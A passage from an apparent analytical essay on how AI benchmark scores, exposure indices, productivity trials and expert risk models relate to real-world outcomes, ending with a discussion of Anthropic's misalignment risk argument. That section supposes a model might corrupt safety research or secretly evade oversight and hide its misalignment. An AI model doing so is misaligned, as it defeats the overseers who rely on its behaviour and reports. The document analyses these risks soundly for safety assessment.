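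In the other test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors on each group of training models so that the test models couldn't influence them. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the factors explained 81%. Using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Predictions improved clearly for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

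The two tests give different results partly because they use different standards. In the unadjusted scores, a second factor would explain about 8% of the total variance, but random data with 96 rows can produce a factor that explains 13%. An 8% factor therefore fails the first test but can still improve predictions slightly.

They also test different claims. A plain average gives all eleven benchmarks the same weight, while three factors let the regression give more weight to the benchmarks that resemble the hidden one. For example, it can predict one version of Terminal-Bench largely from another. This helps with any benchmark, and the average improvement was larger on the eight non-economic ones, at 0.048. The predictive result is therefore evidence that the twelve benchmarks measure more than one thing, but not that professional work is a separate ability. Hiding all four economic benchmarks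 at once would test that better, but Zhu didn't do this.

The gain also depends on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the models into groups, using three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18, respectively. The ridge regression result deserves more weight, because these methods predicted worse than ridge regression even from the plain average, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, which makes a gain of 0.037 less convincing than its interval suggests.

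A single index gives most of the information needed to compare models released a year apart, and a reversal like the one between Systems A and B is unlikely. Someone choosing between two models from the same month should look at the separate scores. The exact figures may not apply to the current index, because all four economic benchmarks had been removed from it by November.

### Saying what a score measures

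Benchmark builders often give no evidence that their scores measure what they are supposed to. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks. Zhu reports that 53.4% of them came with any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

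Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that testers should begin with an explicit theory of capability, because every way of summarizing results already assumes one. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative. A fitted scale like Epoch AI's assumes an underlying ability and questions of different difficulty. Another theory describes a system by the skills it has mastered. If a question requires several skills, then

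$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if the system has all of them} \\ g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose 50 questions require reading an invoice, and another 50 require reading an invoice and applying a tax rule. One system passes all of the first 50 and none of the others, while another passes half of each. Both average 50%. Under the skill model, these results would mean that the first system can read invoices but can't apply the tax rules. A firm that needs only the reading could use the first system immediately, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

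Jo and Wilson don't claim that any one theory is correct. They also point out that all the theories treat errors as random, whereas an AI system may fail because of how a question is worded. Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question. Testers can reduce this problem by writing several versions of each question. Jo and Wilson provide an "Evaluation Card" on which testers can record and justify their assumptions.

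Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, replace the single score with a profile of 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's intentions. They rated benchmark items from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability they demand, then estimated the level at which each of six AI systems begins to fail. They also asked 410 employees how important each capability is to their work. The employees didn't have to judge AI, so their ratings stay useful when a new model is released. The systems' levels varied more across capabilities than across model families, which is a good reason to publish the profile.

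Weighting a profile by importance can bring back the problem with averages. Suppose a task depends 70% on memory, where a system reaches level 5, and 30% on understanding a customer, where it reaches level 1. The weighted score is 3.8 out of 5, but if the task requires at least level 3 in understanding the customer, the system will probably fail. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their weights don't test for such minimum levels, and they recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

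## Checking the aggregate against what happens at work

Analysts often check an exposure index or a benchmark score against what happens in workplaces. This tests predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts an outcome that nobody used to build it. The outcome has to match the claim being tested. For example, if AI can halve the time a clerk needs to match invoices, but the firm forbids staff to put customer data into AI tools, nobody will use AI for the task. That lack of use doesn't show that AI can't halve the time.

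Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe this with a simple model. A worker adopts AI for task $t$ if the productivity gain $g_t$ is greater than the worker's cost of adopting it, which includes learning the tool and getting permission to use it. The share of workers who adopt is then

$$a_t = F_t(g_t)$$

where $F_t(g)$ is the share whose cost is no more than $g$. An exposure score is a guess about $g_t$. If few people use AI for a task with a high score, the score may be wrong or the costs may be high, and adoption figures alone can't tell us which. To refute a claim about technical potential, someone has to try AI on the task and find that it doesn't help.

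Output depends on adoption as well as potential. In the same model, AI raises total output by

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \sum_t \omega_t\, a_t\, g_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work. If a task makes up 10% of work, AI raises productivity on it by 50% and 40% of workers use AI for it, output rises by 2%. An analyst who assumed that everyone used it would expect 5%.

Employment is less directly connected to exposure. If AI doubles what a clerk can do in an hour, firms need half as many clerks for the same amount of bookkeeping. But if bookkeeping gets cheaper and customers order 50% more of it, employment falls by only a quarter, and if they order three times as much, it rises by half. Wages may change instead of employment, or change later. So a measure of exposure can be right even if employment in the exposed jobs grows. Only a claim that AI replaces workers implies that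 employment is lower than it would otherwise have been.

### The 2013 scores and five years of employment

Coelli and Borland allowed for this when they compared Frey and Osborne's scores with the growth of 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They asked whether occupations with higher scores had grown more slowly, not whether 47% of jobs had disappeared.

Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, which was 3.5 percentage points less than in the others, but that difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.148$). The full range of probabilities predicted growth better than the 0.7 cut-off did. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 points less than one with a probability of 0 ($p = 0.006$). The probabilities therefore had some predictive value, although they explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

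Coelli and Borland then added a much older classification, which economists have commonly used since 2003 to study computers and jobs. It groups occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as cashier, file clerk and data entry keyer, grew by about 1% over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%.

| What the model includes | Difference in growth between probabilities of 1 and 0 | Variation in growth explained |
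|---|---|---|
| 2013 scores | −6.6 points | 2.4% |
| 2013 scores and the four groups | −2.7 points ($p = 0.345$) | 8.4% |
| The four groups | not included | 8.2% |

Once the model included the four groups, the scores added almost nothing. The scores overlap heavily with the groups. By the 2013 scores, 81% of employment in routine mental occupations was at high risk, compared with 12% in non-routine mental ones. The result was similar with an index of how routine each occupation's tasks are and over the longer period from 2010 to 2018.

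The conclusion that the scores add no value for forecasting is a little too strong for this evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.7 points runs from about −8.3 to +2.9, so the scores may have added nothing or quite a lot. Five years is also a short time to test a forecast of "perhaps a decade or two". Such a short period favours the older measure, because in 2013 firms were already using computers for routine work but had hardly begun to use the machine learning that Frey and Osborne had in mind.

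Some of the misses are still informative. Personal care aides had a high-risk score, yet their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Coelli and Borland also found that the third of jobs needing the least dexterity and work in cramped spaces grew 6.3 points less than the middle third. Frey and Osborne's theory of bottlenecks implies this result, but their scores imply the opposite. The third needing the most also grew less than the middle third, though that difference could be due to chance, so the evidence supports the theory only weakly.

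None of this helps us choose between 47% and 9%. If we moved every score halfway towards 0.5, the headline share would fall by a third, but the AUC and the fit of such a regression would stay the same.

### Who uses AI at work

Bick and colleagues tested exposure scores against AI adoption by surveying nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey was designed to represent US adults aged 18 to 64. It showed workers the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for their occupation, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The true share may be higher, because people don't always notice AI that is built into other software.

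The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues explain 5% of the variation in adoption between occupations when tasks that need further software get no credit, 40% when they get half credit and 50% when they get full credit. Across tasks, the figures are 7%, 34% and 44%. The measure by Felten and colleagues, which links AI benchmarks to the abilities a job requires, explains 53% across occupations. A 2018 score for exposure to machine learning explains less than 1%.

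Full credit may work best because much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 now exists. Scores without credit may also do poorly because raters had trouble judging which tasks needed extra software. Bick and colleagues measured how well the scores track adoption, so their result doesn't show that full credit gives the right level of exposure.

The scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Knowing a worker's detailed occupation explains about 18% of the variation between workers, and the two best exposure scores explain 8% to 9%. This sounds like a failure of the scores, but it is mostly a limit on what any score for occupations could do. Suppose there are two equally large occupations, and 30% of workers use AI in one and 70% in the other. Even a score that matches both rates perfectly explains only

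$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 16\%$$

of the variation between workers, because most of it lies within the occupations. By this standard, the exposure scores capture nearly half of what there is to capture.

Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has an adoption rate above 70% among the people who do it. Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the person than on the task. The task alone explains 11% of the variation, while the task and the individual together explain 44%. Age, education, race and sex account for very little of that increase.

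Part of the explanation may be that people learn to use AI on one task and then try it on others. Among current users, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than comparable workers who had not. The early users may have been keener to begin with, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks are ones many people use AI for, and found that they were more likely to use AI for the task in question too. That is better evidence of learning, provided that keen users don't choose jobs with those tasks. If learning does drive adoption, an unchanged exposure score that predicts poorly today could predict better in a few years.

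The largest gaps between expected and actual AI use are in clerical work. Bick and colleagues would have expected 54% of receptionists to use AI based on the full-credit scores, but only 8% did. The expected and actual figures were 56% and 27% for data entry keyers, and 61% and 30% for customer service representatives. Rules about confidential records, limited technical skills or little reason to work faster could explain these gaps. Raters may also overestimate what AI can do for clerks, whose tasks AI raters disagreed about most in the British Civil Service study.

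Some gaps in the other direction are harder to believe. The survey puts AI use among construction equipment operators at 61%, compared with an expected 20%. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where sampling error alone gives a margin of around 21 points. Among the ten largest gaps from hundreds of occupations, several will be due in large part to chance.

### What chat logs record

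AI companies can see what people do with their products, so they don't have to rely on workers' memories. But the number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is, how many people use AI for it and how many chats each use takes. If equal numbers of clerks use AI for reconciliations and for letters, but a reconciliation takes five chats and a letter takes one, reconciliations will appear five times as often.

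A classifier also has to infer what job a chat belongs to. It may put a clerk's request for help wording a payment reminder under "Edit written materials or documents". Bick and colleagues report that more than 15% of OpenAI's chats are in that category, although O\*NET lists it for the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The shares of AI use by task in their survey correlate at only 0.11 with those in OpenAI's chats, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. A few very large categories cause much of this disagreement. Rank correlations are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the companies' data and 0.62 to 0.69 among the three companies.

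Mouchel and colleagues compared their ratings with Anthropic's measure of Claude use, which always gives zero to tasks that the 2023 ratings judged unexposed. The formula for task $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{observations}_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times m_i$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\beta_i$ is the task's score in the 2023 ratings, with half credit for tasks that need additional software. The multiplier $m_i$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. The middle condition excludes the unexposed tasks.

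This can make the 2023 ratings look accurate when they aren't. Imagine 200 tasks, 100 of them rated as exposed, where people use Claude heavily for 20 of the exposed tasks and 20 of the unexposed ones. The ratings then have no relation to actual use. But the formula counts use for 20% of the exposed tasks and none of the unexposed ones, so the ratings seem to predict use.

In Mouchel and colleagues' comparison, the same condition works against the new ratings. A correct rating of "exposed" for one of the other 20 tasks counts as a mistake. The new ratings matched recorded use better than the old ones did despite this penalty, so the result is somewhat more impressive than it looks. The plain average of the seven models is the version to trust here, because Mouchel and colleagues didn't fit it to Claude data. Part of its advantage on individual tasks comes from its finer scale, since the 2023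 ratings allow only three values and leave many tasks tied. Repeating the comparison with the raw number of chats, without the middle condition, would remove the circularity.

Data on Claude usage would describe only the people who use Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product and 52% in its business channel, but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

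Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of conversation data matters by building the same exposure index ten times. They kept the 2023 ratings, the employment data (13.1 million observations from 2015 to 2024) and the statistical method, and changed only which platform's conversations they used as weights. The estimated effect of exposure on employment after 2022 changed by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered employment by an estimated 0.12 percentage points with the earliest data from Claude's consumer product and 0.22 with the latest. Switching from consumer to business data reversed the sign of the estimate in every release that had both.

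They then corrected for who uses each platform by dividing an occupation's score by

$$\psi_o = \frac{\text{occupation's share of conversations}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

On consumer Claude, $\psi_o$ is about 9.4 for computer and mathematical occupations and 0.08 for food preparation. The correction shrank the estimated effect by 93% for Claude, leaving it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% for Microsoft Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely.

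Bick and colleagues' survey suggests that AI's greater usefulness to programmers explains only a small part of their overrepresentation, so correcting for it removes little real information. Computer and information research scientists have the highest adoption rate of any occupation, but at 87% it is about twice that of the average worker, not nine times. The rest must come from how intensively each person uses AI and which company's product they prefer. Yin and Ogut also can't correct for differences within an occupation, such as whether the bookkeepers who use Claude do the same work as those who don't.

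### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI may already be affecting employment. The study uses monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed ones. The study found no clear effect for older workers.

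A relative decline of 16% is possible even if fewer than 16% of these jobs disappeared. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. If employment in the comparison group had grown by a hypothetical 12%, the ratio would be 0.94/1.12, a relative decline of 16%. Much of that gap would come from growth in the comparison group rather than job losses in the exposed occupations.

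Rising interest rates could produce a similar pattern if they hurt the kinds of firms that employ many young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers in the same firm in the same month, so a shock that hits everyone at a firm equally can't explain the result. The pattern also remained when they left out technology firms, computer occupations or jobs that people can do remotely. Exposure didn't predict young people's employment in earlier years, including during the jump in unemployment at the start of the pandemic.

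These checks rule out many explanations, but not a shock that hits some occupations within a firm harder than others. A company that hired too many analysts and support staff in 2021 might stop recruiting them in 2023 but keep recruiting warehouse workers. Young people would be affected first, since a hiring freeze hurts people looking for their first job more than those who already have one. The gap also opens in late 2022 and early 2023, which is hard to explain by AI alone because ChatGPT had only just appeared and few firms could have reorganized their work around it. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but payroll records can't show that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that other factors may have contributed.

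The 2025 study of language models and unemployment found low unemployment in exposed occupations. This would be compatible with fewer graduates finding first jobs, because unemployment statistics assign people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't appear under any occupation.

It is less clear how much the 16% depends on the choice of exposure measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared fifths of the exposure ranking, so a measure that is uniformly too high or too low would give the same result, but one that ranks occupations differently might not. Mouchel and colleagues' calibrated index ranks occupations much as the 2023 ratings do when future software gets half credit in those ratings, but quite differently when it gets none.

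Brynjolfsson and colleagues give customer service representatives as one of their two examples of highly exposed jobs, but the occupation would rank much lower if we sorted occupations by how many workers use AI. That might be the wrong ranking for this purpose, because a firm can replace its support staff with a chatbot that none of them ever used, and a survey of the remaining staff would record no adoption.

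Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding about types of AI use is more fragile. Employment of young workers fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks and grew where they mostly use it to assist their own work. This distinction is based on users' conversations with Claude, so it depends on who those users are. Yin and Ogut's results give good reason to repeat the analysis with data from other platforms.

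### A randomized trial with software developers

Evaluators can directly test one link, between a system's benchmark score and the time people save by using it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

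Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time on the tasks by 24%. Economists expected a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

AI systems already looked very good at programming by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the best SWE-bench score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. That rise is compatible with the slowdown Becker and colleagues found, because a pass rate doesn't measure how fast the person would have been without help. Developers in their study lost more time on tasks they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

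The formula for trying AI first and doing the task by hand if it fails can show why familiarity matters. Suppose that prompting the AI and reviewing its work takes 30 minutes, and that the result is usable 40% of the time. A developer who knows the code and needs 60 minutes alone will now need

$$30 + 0.6 \times 60 = 66 \text{ minutes}$$

on average, or 10% more. A newcomer who needs 180 minutes alone will need 138, or 23% less. The AI and its pass rate are the same in both cases. METR's time horizons use human times from people new to a project, so they can't by themselves show how much time an expert in that project would save.

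Becker and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen developers working on large, mature projects with strict standards are an unusual group. The 19% slowdown was also measured with tools from early 2025, which current AI systems have long surpassed. The lasting result is the gap of about 39 percentage points between the developers' estimated speedup and the measured slowdown.

### Why the follow-up trial is hard to read

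METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable.

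The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

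Holding back tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six tenths of a developer's work and 60% on the rest. The overall saving is

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 27\%$$

but if the developer submits only the first kind of task, the trial will find 5%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low. That is likely, though developers choose tasks by how much time they *expect* AI to save, and the first trial showed how wrong those expectations can be. Some developers in that trial also said that AI made the work less tiring, which is a good reason to want it even if it saves no time.

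Time also became harder to measure, because a developer who starts an AI agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long the first task took.

Asking people about their productivity is cheaper and doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median estimates from 349 technical workers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week without it, and that nobody would have considered worth a week of work.

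The answers may be too high even as estimates of value. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR could look at the public work of two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and it was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample was also far from random, with a response rate of about 2% among people contacted by email.

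METR is now considering several other designs. More developers might agree to work without AI if the experiments were shorter and perhaps better paid. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but the tasks would resemble their real work less. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but those who rely on AI most would have even more reason not to take part.

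## Moving from capability scores to risk estimates

Frey and Osborne's 47% described what machines could do, as they said in their more careful passages, but many readers took it as the chance of losing a job. Getting from one to the other takes at least two more probabilities. The employer has to adopt the machine, and then has to cut the job instead of giving the worker something else to do:

$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{automatable}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{automatable}) \times P(\text{cut} \mid \text{adopted})$$

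If the bookkeeping clerks' score of 0.98 is accurate, 40% of employers adopt the technology within ten years, and a quarter of those employers cut the job, then the chance of job loss is about 10%.

People make the same mistake with AI tests when they read a benchmark score as a level of danger. A system that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises doesn't have a 60% chance of causing a serious attack. Someone has to attempt one, the attempt has to work against a real target, and the damage can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster. In the simplest form,

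$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{severity}$$

Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts a year and that AI raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successes goes from 1 to 3, and if each does the same damage, expected harm triples. The chance of at least one success in the year rises from 63% to 95%, if the attempts are independent. On a benchmark, a gain of two percentage points would look like noise. A rise from 90% to 92% would also add two expected successes but increase expected harm by only about 2%.

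The other terms can change too. If cheaper attacks draw more attackers and attempts rise to 300, the expected number of successes is 9. If defenders then use the same AI to repair their systems and bring the success rate back to 1%, that number falls to 3. The benchmark score could be the same in both cases.

### Hardest steps and open routes

Averages suit most economic claims because savings add up. If AI saves a clerk six hours a week on reconciliations and none on telephone calls, the firm still gains six hours. An attack that fails at one necessary step gains nothing from the steps that worked. Here is an invented attack with four independent steps, three of them easy:

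| | Each easy step | Hardest step | Average step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 95% | 2% | 72% | 1.7% |
| AI perfects the easy steps | 100% | 2% | 76% | 2% |
| AI helps with the hardest step | 95% | 20% | 76% | 17% |

The two AI systems have the same average, but one hardly changes the risk and the other multiplies it by ten. The arithmetic is the same as for the steps of a whole project, except that a tester assessing danger should find the hardest step first and test it thoroughly.

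When attackers can choose between several routes, the average misleads in the other direction, by understating the risk. Suppose AI is useless for nine methods of attack and succeeds 90% of the time with the tenth. Its average is 9%, but an attacker who knows which method works has a 90% chance of success. A second system that succeeds 9% of the time with every method has the same average but is much less dangerous per attempt. The first system would still be a poor choice for varied office work if it failed at nearly every task.

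### A risk model built on benchmark scores

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have tried to estimate the missing terms for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. Their equation splits the number of attempts in two:

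$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

The method has six steps. The researchers first chose the attack scenarios, with help from four cybersecurity experts, and then divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Next they used threat reports and past cases to estimate the expected damage with little or no AI, and had one expert check each baseline. They measured AI capability by scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts then estimated how each term in the equation would change if AI could do benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a computer drew many random values from the experts' ranges and combined them into a distribution of annual damage.

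Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between (a Delphi study). For the other eight, the researchers relied on AI models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

The nine experts differed widely in how sure they were of their own estimates. They disagreed much more about quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some of the contrast between quantities and probabilities comes from the scale, because a probability can't exceed 1. Estimates of 0.1% and 10% are only about ten percentage points apart but imply a hundredfold difference in expected harm.

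Modest disagreement about each term adds up quickly. Suppose that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success could each be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, their product could be off by a factor of about

$$3^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.7$$

in either direction. If an expert who overestimates one term tends to overestimate them all, it could be off by 27.

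The order of averaging matters as well. Suppose one expert thinks AI will change nothing, while another thinks it will quadruple both the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Averaging each term across experts and then multiplying gives 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25 times the baseline. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 1 and 16, which average 8.5. Murray and colleagues work out each expert's distribution first and then mix them, which is better because it keeps each expert's estimates together. Readers can also see from the mixed distribution that the experts disagree, which they couldn't tell from 6.25 alone.

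The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but usually predicted smaller increases in the quantities and a lower total risk. They were also more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. This certainty isn't evidence of accuracy, since raters who share an error can agree closely.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than at baseline. It rose again when the researchers assumed that AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. The method can't distinguish between systems beyond that point, because two systems with perfect scores get the same risk estimate even if one is far more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The risk models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. If two experts' total risk estimates differ tenfold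 only because they disagree about the number of attackers, another hacking benchmark won't settle the disagreement, but better data on criminal groups might.

### Testing people instead of models

A randomized trial can measure how much AI raises a person's chance of success, which experts otherwise have to guess. Researchers give AI to some participants, chosen at random, and compare their results with those of the rest. The difference is called uplift.

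*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help novices with complex biological tasks. Access to the models didn't raise the rate at which participants finished within the study period, but exploratory analyses suggested that it helped them get started and get further. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone use laboratory equipment teaches things that text doesn't.

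Language models did well on written tests of biological knowledge at the time, so anyone who treated those scores as a measure of uplift would have expected a larger effect. The result is strong evidence that knowledge tests can overstate how much AI helps an untrained person in the lab, but much weaker evidence that the uplift was zero. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, 5% finish without AI, and AI doubles this to 10%. A standard test would miss the difference about four times out of five, even though doubling the success rate also doubles the expected harm. The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, or about the AI of late 2026, which is far more capable than the models of mid-2025.

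Trials on a computer are cheaper than laboratory trials and can cover more tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with scientific training did the tasks that needed programming. Adding more questions does not increase the sample of ten people, and none of the tasks tests whether someone can work in a laboratory.

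Even a perfect trial of either kind gives only one term of the formula, because it doesn't measure how many people would try to do harm or how much damage they would do.

### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

The largest AI developers define capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards and then judge whether a model has them. They mostly don't calculate expected harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of capability it tracked. An internal safety group reviewed the test results and other evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the final decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year defined "critical capability levels" and called for tests to give warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds, and the company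 now publishes risk reports in which it presents its arguments about whether its models have reached them.

To get the answer, the three companies usually use something like a process of elimination, and none of them averages its tests. If a model fails at tasks that are easier than the dangerous one, it probably can't do the dangerous one either. Once it passes them, the tests no longer rule out the dangerous task, and the developer has to write harder tests or find other evidence.

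In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on material Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a few tests of its own. No formula converts benchmark scores into a conclusion about whether a model can automate research, so the conclusion depends on the judgment of the people who weigh the scores.

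Anthropic's own judgments have moved the same way. Most of the tests of autonomous work for its February 2026 risk report were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR notes in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few people, answer options that were too coarse, and poor framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

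By August, the threshold for automated AI research had become numerical, and AI would cross it by doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to a report on the trading platform Webull, the company was less confident than before that it was below its threshold, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

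*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated one of Anthropic's indicators as 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own analysis of benchmark trends found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

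With that much uncertainty, the gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 matters no more than the gap between a delivery driver's 0.69 and the cutoff of 0.7. The result also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If progress was exactly twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

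METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models may well have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because a threshold describes what a model can do, while risk also depends on how people and the model use that capability. This is Murray and colleagues' main objection to thresholds. A company that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards have reduced it, or whether they are enough.

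### The same conclusion on different grounds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a risk estimate in its section on misalignment. The danger there is that a model with wide access inside a company or government might use that access for harmful ends of its own, for example by corrupting safety research. Anthropic argues from eight claims that the risk is low. In simplified form, it divides misalignment into kinds $k$ and considers three things about each:

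$$\text{risk} = \sum_k P(\text{misalignment}_k) \times \text{harm}_k \times P(\text{safeguards fail}_k)$$

For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the first term is high because staff have seen models behave badly, so the argument rests on low expected harm and on safeguards. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, the argument rests mostly on the first term, which Anthropic considers very low. Anthropic calls it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in that case.

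Multiplying small numbers is risky when one mistake could raise several of them at once. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly getting round oversight, and much of the rest depends on it, since finding no signs of misalignment is reassuring only if a model couldn't have hidden them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unnoticed misalignment has a 1% chance and safeguards a 10% chance of failing, for a product of 0.1%. Now allow a 5% chance that the model is good at hiding, in which case both figures are 50%:

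$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 25\% \approx 1.3\%$$

The risk is about 13 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case.

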